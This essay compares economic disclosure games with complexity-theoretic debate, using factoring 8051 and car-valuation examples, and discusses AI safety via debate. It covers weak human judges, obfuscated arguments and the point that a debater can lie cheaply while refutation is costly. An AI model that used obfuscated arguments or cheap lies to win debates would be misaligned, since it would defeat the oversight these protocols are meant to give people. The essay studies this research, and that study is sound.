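# Informed Evidence Holders and Provers Who Must Compute the Truth

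## Advocates who know the answer and advocates who must work it out

Economists and computer scientists both study how someone can learn the truth from advocates who mainly want to win. In the economists' models of persuasion, a seller or a litigant tries to move the decision of a buyer or a court. The computer scientists' models come from complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that measures how many steps a problem takes to solve. Since 2018, AI researchers have used these models to ask how people might supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. In both sets of models, rivals argue, a party with less knowledge or computing power decides, and the theorist asks whether the truth comes out. The economists' advocate usually starts out knowing the truth and can often prove it at no cost, while the computer scientists' advocate starts with a problem and some amount of computation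 to use on it.

A judge wants to know whether 8051 is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers) or prime. She will do a long division or two, but not dozens. The first advocate has been given the factor 83. He shows it to the judge, who divides 8051 by 83, gets exactly 97, and knows that 8051 is composite. The second advocate has only the number 8051. If he tries the primes in order, he will fail twenty-two times before he reaches 83. (He may notice that 8051 is 90² − 7², which gives 83 × 97 at once, but this trick is quick only when the two factors are close together.) The judge does the same single division in both cases, but the second advocate must first find the factor himself.

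### What the first advocate has

In economics, the *state* is the fact on which the decision depends. Here it is whether 8051 is composite; in a market model it might be a product's quality. The advocate is a *sender*, and the judge, who hears the senders and decides, is the *receiver*. An *informed sender* knows the state before speaking, or has at least seen a signal of it, such as the result of one test on the product.

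The slip with 83 on it is *hard evidence*, meaning a message that a sender can send only when what it shows is true. Nobody can show the judge such a slip for 8053, because 8053 is prime. The sentence "this number is composite" is not hard evidence, because a sender can say it about either number.

Hard evidence also lets the receiver learn from silence. Suppose the judge knows that a sender who wants the answer "composite" holds a factor whenever one exists. If he shows none, she can conclude that the number is prime without any proof from the other side. Similar reasoning underlies the economic result that senders with opposed interests can, under the right conditions, reveal everything to the receiver. This reasoning fails with the second advocate, because he may show no factor either when the number is prime or when he stopped searching at 79 before finding one.

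### Knowing that factors exist without having one

The first advocate learns the answer from the slip of paper and can also use the slip to prove it. A third advocate can learn the answer without the slip by running the Miller–Rabin test, which Gary Miller devised in 1976 and Michael Rabin put into its present randomised form in 1980. The test checks for a violation of a condition that every odd prime satisfies.

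For an odd number n, we halve n − 1 until we reach an odd number d. We then pick a base a, raise it to the power d, and keep only the remainder on division by n. We keep squaring that remainder, reducing each result the same way, until one more squaring would bring the exponent to n − 1. If n is prime and does not divide a, either the first remainder is 1 or n − 1 appears in the sequence. This is because raising a to the power n − 1 then always leaves remainder 1, and the only remainders whose square leaves 1 are 1 and n − 1.

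For 8051 the sequence is short. Since 8050 is 2 × 4025, the advocate needs only the remainder when 2 to the power 4025 is divided by 8051. He avoids writing out the power, which has more than 1,200 digits, by building it up through squaring and doubling and taking the remainder after each step. After eleven squarings and eight doublings he gets 460. If 8051 were prime, he would have got 1 or 8050. The result therefore shows that 8051 is composite, but it doesn't reveal the factors, 83 and 97.

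When the test returns "composite", the answer is certain, but "prime" is only probable because some composite numbers pass for some bases. Any odd composite number passes for at most a quarter of the bases, so the chance that it passes for twenty bases drawn at random is below one in a trillion.

The third advocate therefore knows the state but lacks the one piece of evidence that this judge can check. However, the base 2 is evidence for a judge willing to do nineteen multiplications, and such a judge could run the test without any advocate. So what counts as hard evidence depends on what the receiver can check.

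A related question, whether the number has a factor other than 1 below a given bound, avoids this difficulty. Miller–Rabin does not settle it, but both possible answers have short proofs. For example, 83 proves that 8051 has a factor below 90. The pair 83 and 97 proves that 8051 has no such factor below 80, because both are prime, their product is 8051, and a number has only one factorisation into primes. The judge can check either proof quickly, but finding it is hard.

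### When the search gets long

Twenty-three divisions are manageable, but larger numbers can require many more. Complexity theorists call a method *efficient* if the number of steps it needs grows at most as a polynomial in the size of the problem, where the size of a number is its count of digits. Miller–Rabin is efficient by this definition, since with school multiplication, doubling the number of digits makes one round take about eight times as long. Trying divisors one by one is not, because every two extra digits can make the search take ten times as long.

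Mathematicians have much better factoring methods than that, but nobody has published an efficient one for non-quantum computers. Large products of two primes of similar size are the hardest to factor. In September 2026, the Anthropic engineer Steve Weis used the company's Claude model to help factor an 896-bit challenge number, which has 270 digits. The work took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. A computer can check the result in a tiny fraction of a second by multiplying the two factors.

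It is a conjecture that no efficient factoring method exists, and in late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found one. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traced the rumours and reported that the Anthropic paper behind them did not concern RSA, an encryption scheme that relies on the difficulty of factoring. According to The Straits Times, no laboratory had publicly claimed to have broken RSA. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) described a proof by Google's Cogentic system, released that month, that would improve a 1992 guarantee on how long factoring takes. The proof still needed checking, and even the improved bound grows faster than any polynomial. As of early December 2026, the public record contained no efficient method. If one appeared, the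 example would need a different hard problem, but the definitions would not change.

### AI debate

AI debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), is a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. Two systems each answer the same question and then take turns making statements. A person picks the winner, for instance the system that said the most useful true thing. The winner gets the reward, so training makes both systems better at winning, and the hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The person does not have to follow everything, because the debaters narrow the dispute to one small point. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one system that writes a large change to a program and another that reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain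 function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single step that calls a library. The disagreement then comes down to which version of the library runs in production, which a person can look up without reading the rest of the code.

In the theory behind the proposal, a debater is called a *prover*, an advocate given a problem and some amount of computation to work on it. The judge is called the *verifier* and is weaker than the provers. It reads their messages, makes a few checks and decides.

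A *witness* is a string that lets someone check a "yes" answer efficiently, as 83 does for the claim that 8051 is composite. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) use the standard definition in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A class of yes-or-no questions has witnesses if there is an efficient checking procedure M such that the answer to a question x is "yes" exactly when M accepts x together with some string w, whose length is polynomial in the length of x. In the example, x is 8051, w is 83, and M is one long division. They care most about cases where x is a task in ordinary language, w is a plan that an AI system proposes, and M is a long examination of the argument that the plan will work.

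A witness in complexity theory is nearly the same thing as hard evidence in economics, but the definition requires only that it exist. Economic models with hard evidence normally assume that the sender already has the evidence. In complexity theory, the prover may have to search for the witness among an enormous number of possible strings.

### When true claims win

*Completeness* is the guarantee that true claims win, and *soundness* is the guarantee that false claims lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state both for a debate in which A argues "yes" and B argues "no". If the true answer is "yes" and A follows the protocol's prescribed strategy, the verifier must accept "yes" with probability at least c, which is above one half, whatever B does. If the true answer is "no" and B follows the prescribed strategy, the verifier must accept "yes" with probability at most s, which is below one half,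 whatever A does. The *honest side* is the prover who has the true claim and follows the prescribed strategy.

The same two numbers describe a judge who hears a single advocate. The judge who checks a factor by division has c = 1 and s = 0, because 83 always convinces her that 8051 is composite and nothing an advocate writes can convince her that 8053 is. A judge who tests the claim "this odd number is prime" with one random Miller–Rabin base has c = 1 and s = 1/4, because every prime passes and a composite number passes with probability at most 1/4. She can make s as small as she likes by trying more random bases.

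The phrase "whatever B does" covers even strategies that would take longer than the age of the universe. The definition treats the honest side's computation separately, and a theorist can choose whether to limit it. The original theory of debate set no limit. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because an advocate with unlimited computation is in the same position as the man with the slip of paper. He would know the factors of a 270-digit number before he began to speak. Unless complexity theorists limit the number of steps the honest side can take, they are assuming, as economists do, that the advocate already knows the answer.

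### Questions answered in one step

A machine can check the answer to a factoring problem, but it can't check much of what people want from AI systems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of drafting laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions and only human judgement can settle what a passage means. Nobody can write down a procedure for that judgement, so theorists represent it with an *oracle*. A machine with an oracle can submit a question and receive the answer in one step, however long the answer would otherwise take to find. Each query to the *human-judgement oracle* represents asking a person one question.

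An oracle can leave the second advocate hardly worse off than the first. Suppose he may ask it whether a number has a factor below any bound he names. By halving the range each time, he can find the smallest factor of 8051 in seven questions. A 270-digit number takes about 450 questions, which is far less work than ten days of computing on thousands of chips.

In the 2023 model, both the provers and the verifier can query the human-judgement oracle, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues interpret these queries differently in training. When the verifier queries the oracle, a real person answers and must be paid for their time. When a prover does, the AI system predicts what a person would say, using what it learned before or during training. In the formal model, both get the right answer in one step.

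### What changes when the advocates must compute

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examines when AI debate tracks truth, and it gives solving a system of algebraic equations as a case where the judge can easily tell who won. But one of the debaters still has to solve the equations. This raises the question of how a theory of truth-finding by rival advocates changes when the advocates have to compute the truth.

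The judge's final check can still take as little work as before. But the honest side may run out of steps before it has an answer, or it may be sure of the answer and have nothing the judge can check. It may also face what AI researchers call an obfuscated argument, a long argument that both sides know is flawed although neither can efficiently find the flawed step.

Lying, meanwhile, can still take little effort. An advocate can claim in one sentence that a 270-digit number has no factor below some bound, and if the claim is false, his opponent may need days of computing to find the factor that refutes it. If the judge instead demanded that the advocate prove his claim, a liar could not, but neither could an honest advocate who had not managed to factor the number, so she could not tell the two apart.

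## What economic models give an informed sender

In economists' standard model, the *disclosure game* (also called a persuasion game), the sender has both the answer and its proof before the game begins. This avoids the problem of the honest advocate who has no evidence to show. The sender can withhold hard evidence but cannot forge it, and the theorist works out how much the receiver learns.

### A seller with four possible cars

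Suppose a used car is worth $1,000, $2,000, $3,000 or $4,000 to a buyer, who thinks each value is equally likely. The seller knows the true value and has an inspection report that proves it. He can show her the report or withhold it. She then pays the car's expected value, given what she has seen.

In the general version, the seller can also tell part of the truth. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lets the sender prove any set of values that contains the true one. The seller of a $3,000 car can prove "exactly $3,000" or "at least $2,000", but not "exactly $4,000". He can also prove "somewhere from $1,000 to $4,000", which amounts to saying nothing.

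Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that the buyer of such a product learns everything. Suppose every seller keeps quiet, so the buyer learns nothing from silence and pays the average value of $2,500. The seller of the $4,000 car would lose $1,500, so he shows his report. Silence can now come only from the three cheaper cars, which are worth $2,000 on average, so the seller of the $3,000 car shows his report too. The two remaining cars average $1,500, so the seller of the $2,000 car does the same. Only the $1,000 car is left, and its seller gets $1,000 whether or not he shows his report. Economists call this *unravelling*. The sellers don't have to act in turn, because the buyer and each seller can work through the steps in their heads.

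Half-truths unravel in the same way. If the seller proves only that the car is worth at least $2,000, the buyer reasons that the owner of a better car would have proved more, and she pays $2,000.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a shorter proof, which he credits to Grossman, that covers every possible statement at once. Any seller can prove his car's exact value, so none will settle for less. But a buyer who understands how sellers behave doesn't overpay on average, so the prices she pays for the four cars must average $2,500, as their values do. Since no seller gets less than his car is worth and the averages are equal, no seller gets more either.

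In Milgrom's model, a salesman has N pieces of data about a product and earns a commission that rises with the quantity he sells. Milgrom requires the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, even one she did not expect. Without this requirement, the model would allow an odd outcome in which the buyer resolves to ignore every report and the salesman therefore never says anything useful.

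For the car, the argument uses six premises:

1. The seller knows the car's value.
2. He can prove that value at no cost.
3. He always wants the buyer to think the car is worth more.
4. The buyer knows that the first three premises hold.
5. She draws the right conclusion from what he shows and from what he keeps back.
6. He foresees what she will pay after each thing he might show, and after silence.

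The fourth premise is strong because, as Milgrom points out, the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

The third premise concerns motives, and it can fail even when the sender knows everything. Suppose the buyer has the evidence and can prove to a seller without competitors that the car is worth $4,000 to her. He will then charge her $4,000, so she gains nothing by proving it. Ali and colleagues show that games of this kind can end in full disclosure, no disclosure, or almost anything in between. In insurance, for example, a customer who discloses everything about her risks may get a contract that leaves her barely better off than she would be without one.

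### Rivals before a credulous arbitrator

Some time later a lorry wrecks the car. Its owner and the insurer disagree about what it was worth, and an arbitrator has to set the payout. The owner wants a high figure and the insurer wants a low one. Both have a copy of the inspection report.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the arbitrator is strategically sophisticated and knows enough about the subject and the parties' preferences. Such an arbitrator can hear the owner alone and treat his silence as the buyer did.

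Now suppose she is credulous. She starts from $2,500, changes her figure only when someone proves something, and never wonders why someone stays silent. If she hears only the owner, he will show a report that proves $3,000 or $4,000, but hide one that proves $1,000 or $2,000 and collect $2,500. If she also hears the insurer, the owner can't gain by hiding a low report, because the insurer will produce it. If the car was worth $2,000, for example, doing so saves the insurer $500. Whatever the car was worth, one of the two gains by proving it, so the arbitrator reaches the figure she would have chosen with full information.

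A half-truth doesn't help the owner either. If he proves only that the car was worth at least $2,000, she might move to $3,000, the middle of the remaining range. But if the true value was $2,000, the insurer still has a reason to show the whole report.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated decision-maker, but it can be if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed or if the decision-maker is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. If the arbitrator heard from the owner and a bank due to be repaid from the payout, both would want a high figure, and both would hide a bad report. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition for full revelation is that, in each state, some sender wants that state to be known.

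For the insurance dispute, the argument needs these premises:

7. Each rival knows the car's value.
8. Each can prove it at no cost.
9. Whenever the arbitrator's figure is wrong, at least one rival prefers the right one.
10. The arbitrator accepts a proof when she sees it, and the rivals know that she will.

The arbitrator no longer has to know what evidence exists or guess at anyone's motives. But each of the two rivals now needs as much knowledge and proof as the lone seller did, because nobody can say in advance which of them an error will hurt.

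### Four abilities that come with one report

The inspection report gives its holder four separate abilities. He knows the answer, he holds evidence for it, he knows where a rival's case fails, and he knows which message will persuade. The table shows which numbered premises rely on each one.

| Ability | Lone seller | Two rivals, credulous arbitrator |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the answer | 1 | 7 |
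| Holding evidence for it | 2 | 8 |
| Knowing where a rival's case fails | Not needed | Follows from 7 and 8 |
| Knowing which message will persuade | 6 | 10 |

Suppose the report is in a sealed envelope, which removes only the sender's knowledge of the answer. The seller can still hand it over, but he hasn't read it, and the buyer knows this. She learns nothing from his silence, so she pays $2,500 for a car that comes without the envelope. If he hands it over, he will also get $2,500 on average. The owner of the $4,000 car doesn't know that he would gain by disclosing, so unravelling never starts. In the insurance dispute, neither side knows whether the report would help or hurt its case, and the arbitrator may be left with her opening figure.

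Now suppose the seller knows the car's value but has no report. He can say that the car is worth $4,000, but so can the owner of any other car. Economists call such unprovable statements *cheap talk*, and here the buyer ignores them and pays $2,500 for every car. The advocate who has run Miller–Rabin is in the same position if the judge will only do long division, because the judge cannot check the result.

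A cost of showing the report also partly prevents the unravelling. If the seller must pay $1,200 to have it certified, the owner of the $2,000 car would keep only $800 after proving its value. He does better by saying nothing, even if the buyer assumes the worst and pays $1,000, so the last step of the unravelling fails.

When informed speakers are rivals, a decision-maker can sometimes learn the truth from much less evidence. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) studied speakers with a limited ability to prove their claims, and found that surprisingly little proof is needed when the decision-maker knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict. The insurance dispute illustrates how this can work. Suppose that nobody can prove what the car was worth, but the insurer can disprove any figure that is too high, perhaps with an old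 repair bill. The arbitrator asks the owner for a figure and accepts it unless the insurer disproves it, in which case she awards $1,000. The owner does best to name the true value, because it is the highest figure that the insurer can't disprove.

This arrangement depends on the insurer knowing where the owner's case fails. If the insurer has a room full of repair bills and can't find the one that disproves the claim, the owner can claim $4,000 for any car.

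With hard evidence, the problem is easy to miss. Neither rival can prove anything false, so a one-sided case can mislead only by leaving something out. The other side can correct this without finding the omission by handing over the whole report, provided the arbitrator can read all of it. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. In his equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. The salesman can do this because he knows how favourable every piece is. If an inspection report has ten thousand pages and the arbitrator will read only one, the insurer may know that the car was worth $2,000, have the complete report, and still lose because he can't find the page that records an earlier crash.

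Finally, the sender may misjudge his audience. Suppose the owner of the $2,000 car thinks the buyer is credulous and stays quiet, hoping for $2,500. If the buyer takes silence as a sign of the worst car, she pays him $1,000. The owners of the two better cars would show their reports to either kind of buyer, so only the last step of the unravelling fails. The rivals need to know less about the arbitrator, only that she accepts an inspection report.

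### Senders who may have nothing to show

Milgrom suggested weakening his assumptions by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible for the buyer to check. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses a model of this kind to study why managers withhold information whose release would move their firm's share price without changing its future earnings. *On Evidence in Games and Mechanism Design* (Dekel, 2016) describes a version in which the seller has perfect evidence with some probability and otherwise has none. He can prove what his evidence shows, but if he has none, he can't prove that.

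Let p be the probability that a seller has a report, and let v* be the price that the buyer pays after silence. Sellers who have a report hide it if their car is worth less than v*. Silence therefore comes from two groups: all the sellers without a report, and the sellers who are hiding a bad one. The price after silence has to equal the average value over both groups:

v* = [(1 − p) × m + p × F × a] / [(1 − p) + p × F]

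Here m is the average value of all the cars, F is the share of cars worth less than v*, and a is the average value of those cars.

If half the sellers have a report, the price after silence is about $2,167. Owners of $1,000 and $2,000 cars hide their reports, and owners of $3,000 and $4,000 cars show theirs. Unravelling stops at the third step because some silent sellers have good cars but no report, which keeps the average up. A seller with a $4,000 car and no report loses more than $1,800. Buyers grow more suspicious of silence as reports become more common. Once more than two-thirds of sellers have a report, owners of $2,000 cars show theirs as well. At 90 percent, the price after silence is about $1,462, and only owners of $1,000 cars hide their reports.

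These prices are the same whether or not a seller without a report knows what his car is worth, because he can only stay silent in either case. A theorist who uses Dye's game to model a sender without evidence therefore doesn't have to decide whether that sender also lacks knowledge.

A rival doesn't necessarily make such a seller show more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, study a model where each of two senders may receive his own separate signal of the state, or none. They find that if showing and hiding evidence are both free, each sender discloses exactly what he would disclose alone. The receiver still gains whatever the second sender shows her.

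When showing evidence is costly, a second sender makes the first disclose less. A sender who is about to pay to show his evidence knows that the truth is better for him than what the receiver would infer from his silence. He expects the other sender's evidence to move the receiver towards the truth on average, so he has less reason to pay. Kartik and colleagues show that a second sender can leave the receiver worse off overall, even if the two senders have opposite interests. When hiding evidence is costly instead, a second sender makes the first disclose more. Honda faced such a cost in 2015, when an American regulator fined it $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

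Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, also studied advocates with imperfect information, and viewed rivalry more favourably. He compared an arbitrator who investigates for herself with one who listens to two opposing parties. He found that listening to the parties is strictly better, even if the investigating arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average. He attributes this to the arbitrator's ability to choose which party has to prove its case.

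For example, suppose that an insurance claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound. An arbitrator who investigates finds proof of the truth 60 percent of the time and otherwise has to guess, so she is wrong in 20 percent of cases. Suppose she relies on the parties instead. If the claim is sound, the owner can prove it 80 percent of the time, and if it is unsound, the insurer can prove that 40 percent of the time. Their average chance of having proof is also 60 percent. If she rejects every claim that the owner fails to prove, she is wrong only when the claim is sound and the owner has no proof, which happens in 10 percent of cases. If she put the burden of proof on the insurer and accepted every claim it failed to disprove, she would be wrong in 30 percent of cases. (If both parties had a 60 percent chance of having proof, she would be wrong in 20 percent of cases, the same as when she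 investigates, so the example illustrates the burden of proof but doesn't reproduce Shin's full result.) Kartik and colleagues say that their findings on costly disclosure qualify arguments like Shin's for adversarial procedures.

### Knowing everything that follows

Dye and Shin let advocates be ignorant, but neither model includes computation. In Dye's game, a seller has a report with a fixed probability p, regardless of what he does or how hard the question is. When an advocate has to find a factor of 8051, however, his chance of having one depends on how long he searches.

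The two kinds of ignorance also differ in what is missing. A seller who has never had the car inspected can't discover the state of the gearbox by thinking about it. The advocate who has only the number 8051 already has all the information he needs, because the number determines whether it is composite and what its factors are. He only has to work them out.

Standard models of knowledge cannot represent this second kind of ignorance. They start with a list of possible states of the world. A person's information rules out some of these states, and the person *knows* a claim if it is true in every state that remains. If claim B follows from claim A, then B is true in every state where A is true, so anyone who knows A also knows B. The same holds for probabilities, because B must be at least as probable as A, so anyone certain of A must also be certain of B. The assumption that an agent knows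 every consequence of what it knows is called *logical omniscience*.

The claim "this number is composite" follows from "this number is 8051", so a logically omniscient advocate knows that the number is composite as soon as he sees it. He also knows its factors immediately, as an advocate with unlimited computation would. He can pick the most persuasive true statement open to him without effort, and he can just as easily spot the error in a rival's argument, however long it is. Three of the four abilities in the table therefore require no work from him, and neither does the fourth when he can calculate the evidence, as he can with a factor.

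The judge is logically omniscient too. If someone tells her the number, she knows whether it is composite and does not need an advocate. In economic models of persuasion, the sender must have seen something the receiver has not. In AI debate, both sides and the judge may have the same question and documents and differ only in how much they can work out, which would be impossible if they were all logically omniscient.

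A theorist can get around this by adding an imaginary state in which 8051 is prime and assuming that, if the number is composite, the advocate receives the factor 83 with probability p. Dye's reasoning about silence then applies. If the judge starts at even odds and p is one half, her probability of "composite" falls to one third when an advocate who wants that answer shows no factor. But the theorist has to get p from outside the model, because it depends on the size of the number, the advocate's method and how long he has been searching, and the model includes none of these. The judge also needs to know p, so she has to know how hard the problem is to interpret an advocate's silence. Milgrom listed limits on the players' ability to process information among the possible extensions of his model.

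### Why economists make the assumption

The main advantage of assuming an informed sender is that it isolates the incentive to conceal. If a seller knows everything, can prove everything for free and still leaves the buyer misinformed, he must have chosen to withhold something. When some sellers are ignorant, as in Dye's game, a seller may be silent because he is hiding evidence or because he has none. The simple case also gives economists a benchmark, since they can add one obstacle at a time, such as a cost of disclosure or a naive receiver, and measure how far the result falls short of full disclosure.

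The assumption that an informed sender also has evidence fits many real sellers. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) begins its defence of verifiable announcements by observing that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets. A manager who learned something from a budget can show people the budget, so it is reasonable to give him both the knowledge and the evidence at once.

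Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart of one furnace's lifetime cost, including fuel. Somebody had to calculate those figures, but the arithmetic is short and the salesman can show the same chart to every customer. Ignoring that calculation is a small error in his case, but it would be a large one for an advocate who gets a new 270-digit number with every case.

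Even a seller who knows his own product may have to pay for some of his evidence. The same article opens with a company that shows investors an audited financial statement, and auditors charge for their work. A seller may prefer not to know something if he has to pay to find it out.

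## When information has to be bought

In some economic models, known as models of *costly acquisition*, the sender starts out ignorant and pays for a chance of receiving a signal about the state. These models partly answer the complaint that economic advocates get the truth for free. They also let us ask whether an advocate will bother to look for information, which the disclosure game leaves out.

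The best-known example is Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999), which gives a reason to hire two partisans, each arguing one side, rather than one person to investigate both.

### One investigator or two advocates

Suppose the arbitrator in the car dispute will award a standard payout unless she learns something new. The car may have had an earlier crash, which would justify a lower payout. It may also have had a new engine, which would justify a higher one. If both are true, they cancel out and the standard payout is right. Each is true with probability one half, independently of the other.

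Investigating either possibility costs $30 worth of effort. If there was a crash, the search finds proof of it half the time, and otherwise it finds nothing. The same goes for the engine. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates the model with α for the probability that a cause has evidence to support it, q for the chance that a search then finds the proof, and K for the cost of the search. The chance that a search succeeds is x = αq, which is one quarter here.

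The arbitrator sees any evidence that turns up, and nobody can forge or hide it. But she cannot promise to pay for evidence or effort, because an outsider enforcing the contract could not verify either. The outsider could verify which payout she awarded, so the fee can depend only on the payout.

Suppose she hires two advocates and promises one of them a fee w if she lowers the payout. He earns it when he proves the crash and the other advocate fails to prove the engine, which happens with probability x(1 − x). Without searching he earns nothing. He therefore searches if

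x(1 − x)w ≥ K, or w ≥ K / [x(1 − x)].

With these numbers the fee is $160. He collects it three times in sixteen, so he earns $30 on average, which is what his effort cost him. The same offer works for the advocate who wants a higher payout, so the arbitrator pays an average of $60 for both searches.

Now suppose she hires one investigator and pays him whenever the payout changes in either direction. One search earns him the fee with probability x. Two searches earn it with probability 2x(1 − x), because he must find exactly one of the two proofs. The second search therefore adds only x(1 − 2x) to his chance of being right for a fee, and he does it only if

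w ≥ K / [x(1 − 2x)].

That comes to $240.

| Searches | Chance of a fee | Average gain after effort, $160 fee | Average gain after effort, $240 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| One | 1/4 | $10 | $30 |
| Both | 3/8 | $0 | $30 |

At $160 he investigates one side and stops. At $240 he is just willing to investigate both, and he earns $90 on average for $60 of effort. Economists call the extra $30 a *rent*. The second search can lose him a fee that the first has already earned. As Beniers and colleagues explain, two conflicting pieces of evidence are worth no more to him than none.

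A higher chance of finding evidence makes this worse. If x rises to 0.4, the single investigator needs a fee of $375 and earns $180 on average for the same $60 of effort. If x is one half or more, no fee can motivate the second search, because it is at least as likely to lose him the fee as to earn it. Paying him when the outcome is the standard payout doesn't help either, since he could get that money without searching.

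All this assumes that he commits to both searches in advance. If he can see the result of one before starting the other, he will stop as soon as he finds something.

The argument for two advocates depends on limits to what the contract can reward. If the arbitrator could pay $120 for each proof, she could hire one investigator to do both searches for an average of $60 and would not need rivals. But partisans may still have an advantage. *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information provided as well as the decision, and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones.

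Another difficulty arises when the search takes time. Beniers and colleagues divide it into two periods, so one advocate may find his proof while the other is still looking. The other can then get the standard payout at best, and he gives up if he earns no fee for it. To keep him searching, the arbitrator must also pay a fee for the standard payout, and an advocate can sometimes collect that fee without doing anything. With the car's numbers and a $30 search cost per period, each advocate would receive on average $127.50 more than the value of his effort. If the advocates instead search in turn, the arbitrator can set the later one's fee after seeing what the earlier one found. This removes the excess, but each side gets only one period of searching unless she is willing to wait longer.

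### When a rival makes the search less worthwhile

Many advocates care about the decision itself and have no contract with the decision maker. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) study such experts in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*. Each expert chooses how much to spend on information and then shows or hides what he finds. He wants to move the decision maker's belief in a particular direction, whatever the truth is.

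Suppose an insurance claim is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and the arbitrator awards the owner $1,000 multiplied by her probability that it is sound. If the claim is sound, a search by the owner will prove it half the time. The arbitrator expects him to search, so if he shows nothing, her probability falls to one third and he gets $333. A proof would bring him $667 more. Since a search succeeds one time in four, searching is worth about $167 to him.

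Now suppose the insurer searches too, and can prove an unsound claim unsound half the time. If both sides stay silent, their silences cancel out and the arbitrator again puts the chance that the claim is sound at one half. The owner of a sound claim then gets $500 without proof, so a proof brings him only $500 more and his search is worth $125. If searching costs $150, he will search if he is the only expert but not if the insurer is searching too.

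The insurer's silence has already moved the arbitrator's belief some way towards the owner's case. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) explains why this happens more generally. When two people disagree about a probability, each expects further information to move the other's belief towards his own, on average. An owner with favourable evidence that he hasn't shown would think the arbitrator too pessimistic, and would expect another expert to correct her. Once he shows the evidence, they no longer disagree, so he expects no further help from that expert. A better-informed second expert therefore reduces what the owner loses by not searching.

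One expert's search discourages another's in this way when their signals are independent given the state and each percentage point of the receiver's belief is worth the same to them. This holds whether the experts are opponents or allies. The second assumption matters, as Kartik and colleagues acknowledge in the 2017 article. If the award were all or nothing and the owner won by default, he would have no reason to search unless there were an insurer who might find evidence against him.

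The extra expert can leave the receiver worse off, because she may get two poorly informed experts instead of one well-informed one. The 2017 article finds that this can happen even when the extra expert doesn't change what the others disclose.

*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) presents an earlier model that we can use to calculate the loss. It adds a penalty for hiding evidence. The receiver states a probability that a claim is true, and her error is the squared distance between that probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if not). Evidence is right 90 percent of the time. A sender chooses his chance x of obtaining evidence, which lowers his payoff by 0.125x², and hiding evidence lowers it by a further 0.1. Moving the receiver's stated probability from 0 to 1 raises his payoff by 1.

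With these values, a lone sender searches until he is certain to have evidence and then shows it whichever way it points. He searches this much because the receiver would take silence as a sign of bad news. Her average squared error is 0.09. If she adds a sender with the opposite bias, each sender has only about a 72 percent chance of obtaining evidence in the model's solution. Both now hide everything unfavourable, because she has more reason to think that a silent sender found nothing. Her average squared error rises to about 0.118. Two senders inform her better than one if searching is very cheap or very expensive, but worse in between. Two senders with the same bias search even less than two with opposite biases.

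Forcing the senders to reveal everything would not fix this. If a sender must show whatever he finds, he cannot expect the evidence to change the receiver's belief on average, so he has no reason to pay for it. Xu and Suen cite work showing that requiring drug companies to disclose clinical trial results would deter them from running the trials.

*Information gatekeepers* tested a related prediction in a laboratory. In its model, two adversaries pay for public information to influence a decision-maker, and when one adversary's costs rise, he gathers less while the other gathers more. The subjects behaved much as predicted, although they gathered too much information more often than too little.

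Two papers from 2026 show how much the case for competition depends on whether senders can show evidence at no cost. In one benchmark in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026), senders can prove the exact state at no cost, and competition does not leave the receiver worse off in any equilibrium. In the 2026 model by Kartik and colleagues, when showing evidence is costly, the receiver can lose even when one of the senders becomes more likely to be informed. Senders do not choose how hard to search in either case, so the 2017 result adds a separate reason for caution.

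### Buying a signal and doing a computation

For some purposes, we can treat a computation as another signal with a price, where the advocate pays for computing time and gets an answer with probability x. But a computation differs from a visit to the garage that once repaired the car.

A logically omniscient insurer would still have to pay $30 to see the garage's records, but it would pay nothing for the factors of 8051. Two garages can hold genuine records that support opposite conclusions, so the arbitrator learns something by hearing about both. But two people who correctly factor the same number get the same factors, so the second calculation is useful to her only if she doubts the first.

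The cost of investigating, K, is the same in every case that Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates take on, but the work of finding a factor depends on the number. If we try the primes in order, 8052 takes one division, 8051 takes twenty-three, and the prime 8053 takes twenty-four before we can stop. When costs vary, the average is a poor guide to the right fee. Suppose that a search costs $10 in half of the arbitrator's cases and $50 in the other half, and the advocates can tell which is which. The average is still $30, but at a fee of $160 the advocates now investigate only the easy cases. To get the hard cases investigated too, the arbitrator must offer about $267, which gives each advocate an average rent of $40 in every easy case. With a computation, the advocates may not know how hard the case is until they are well into it.

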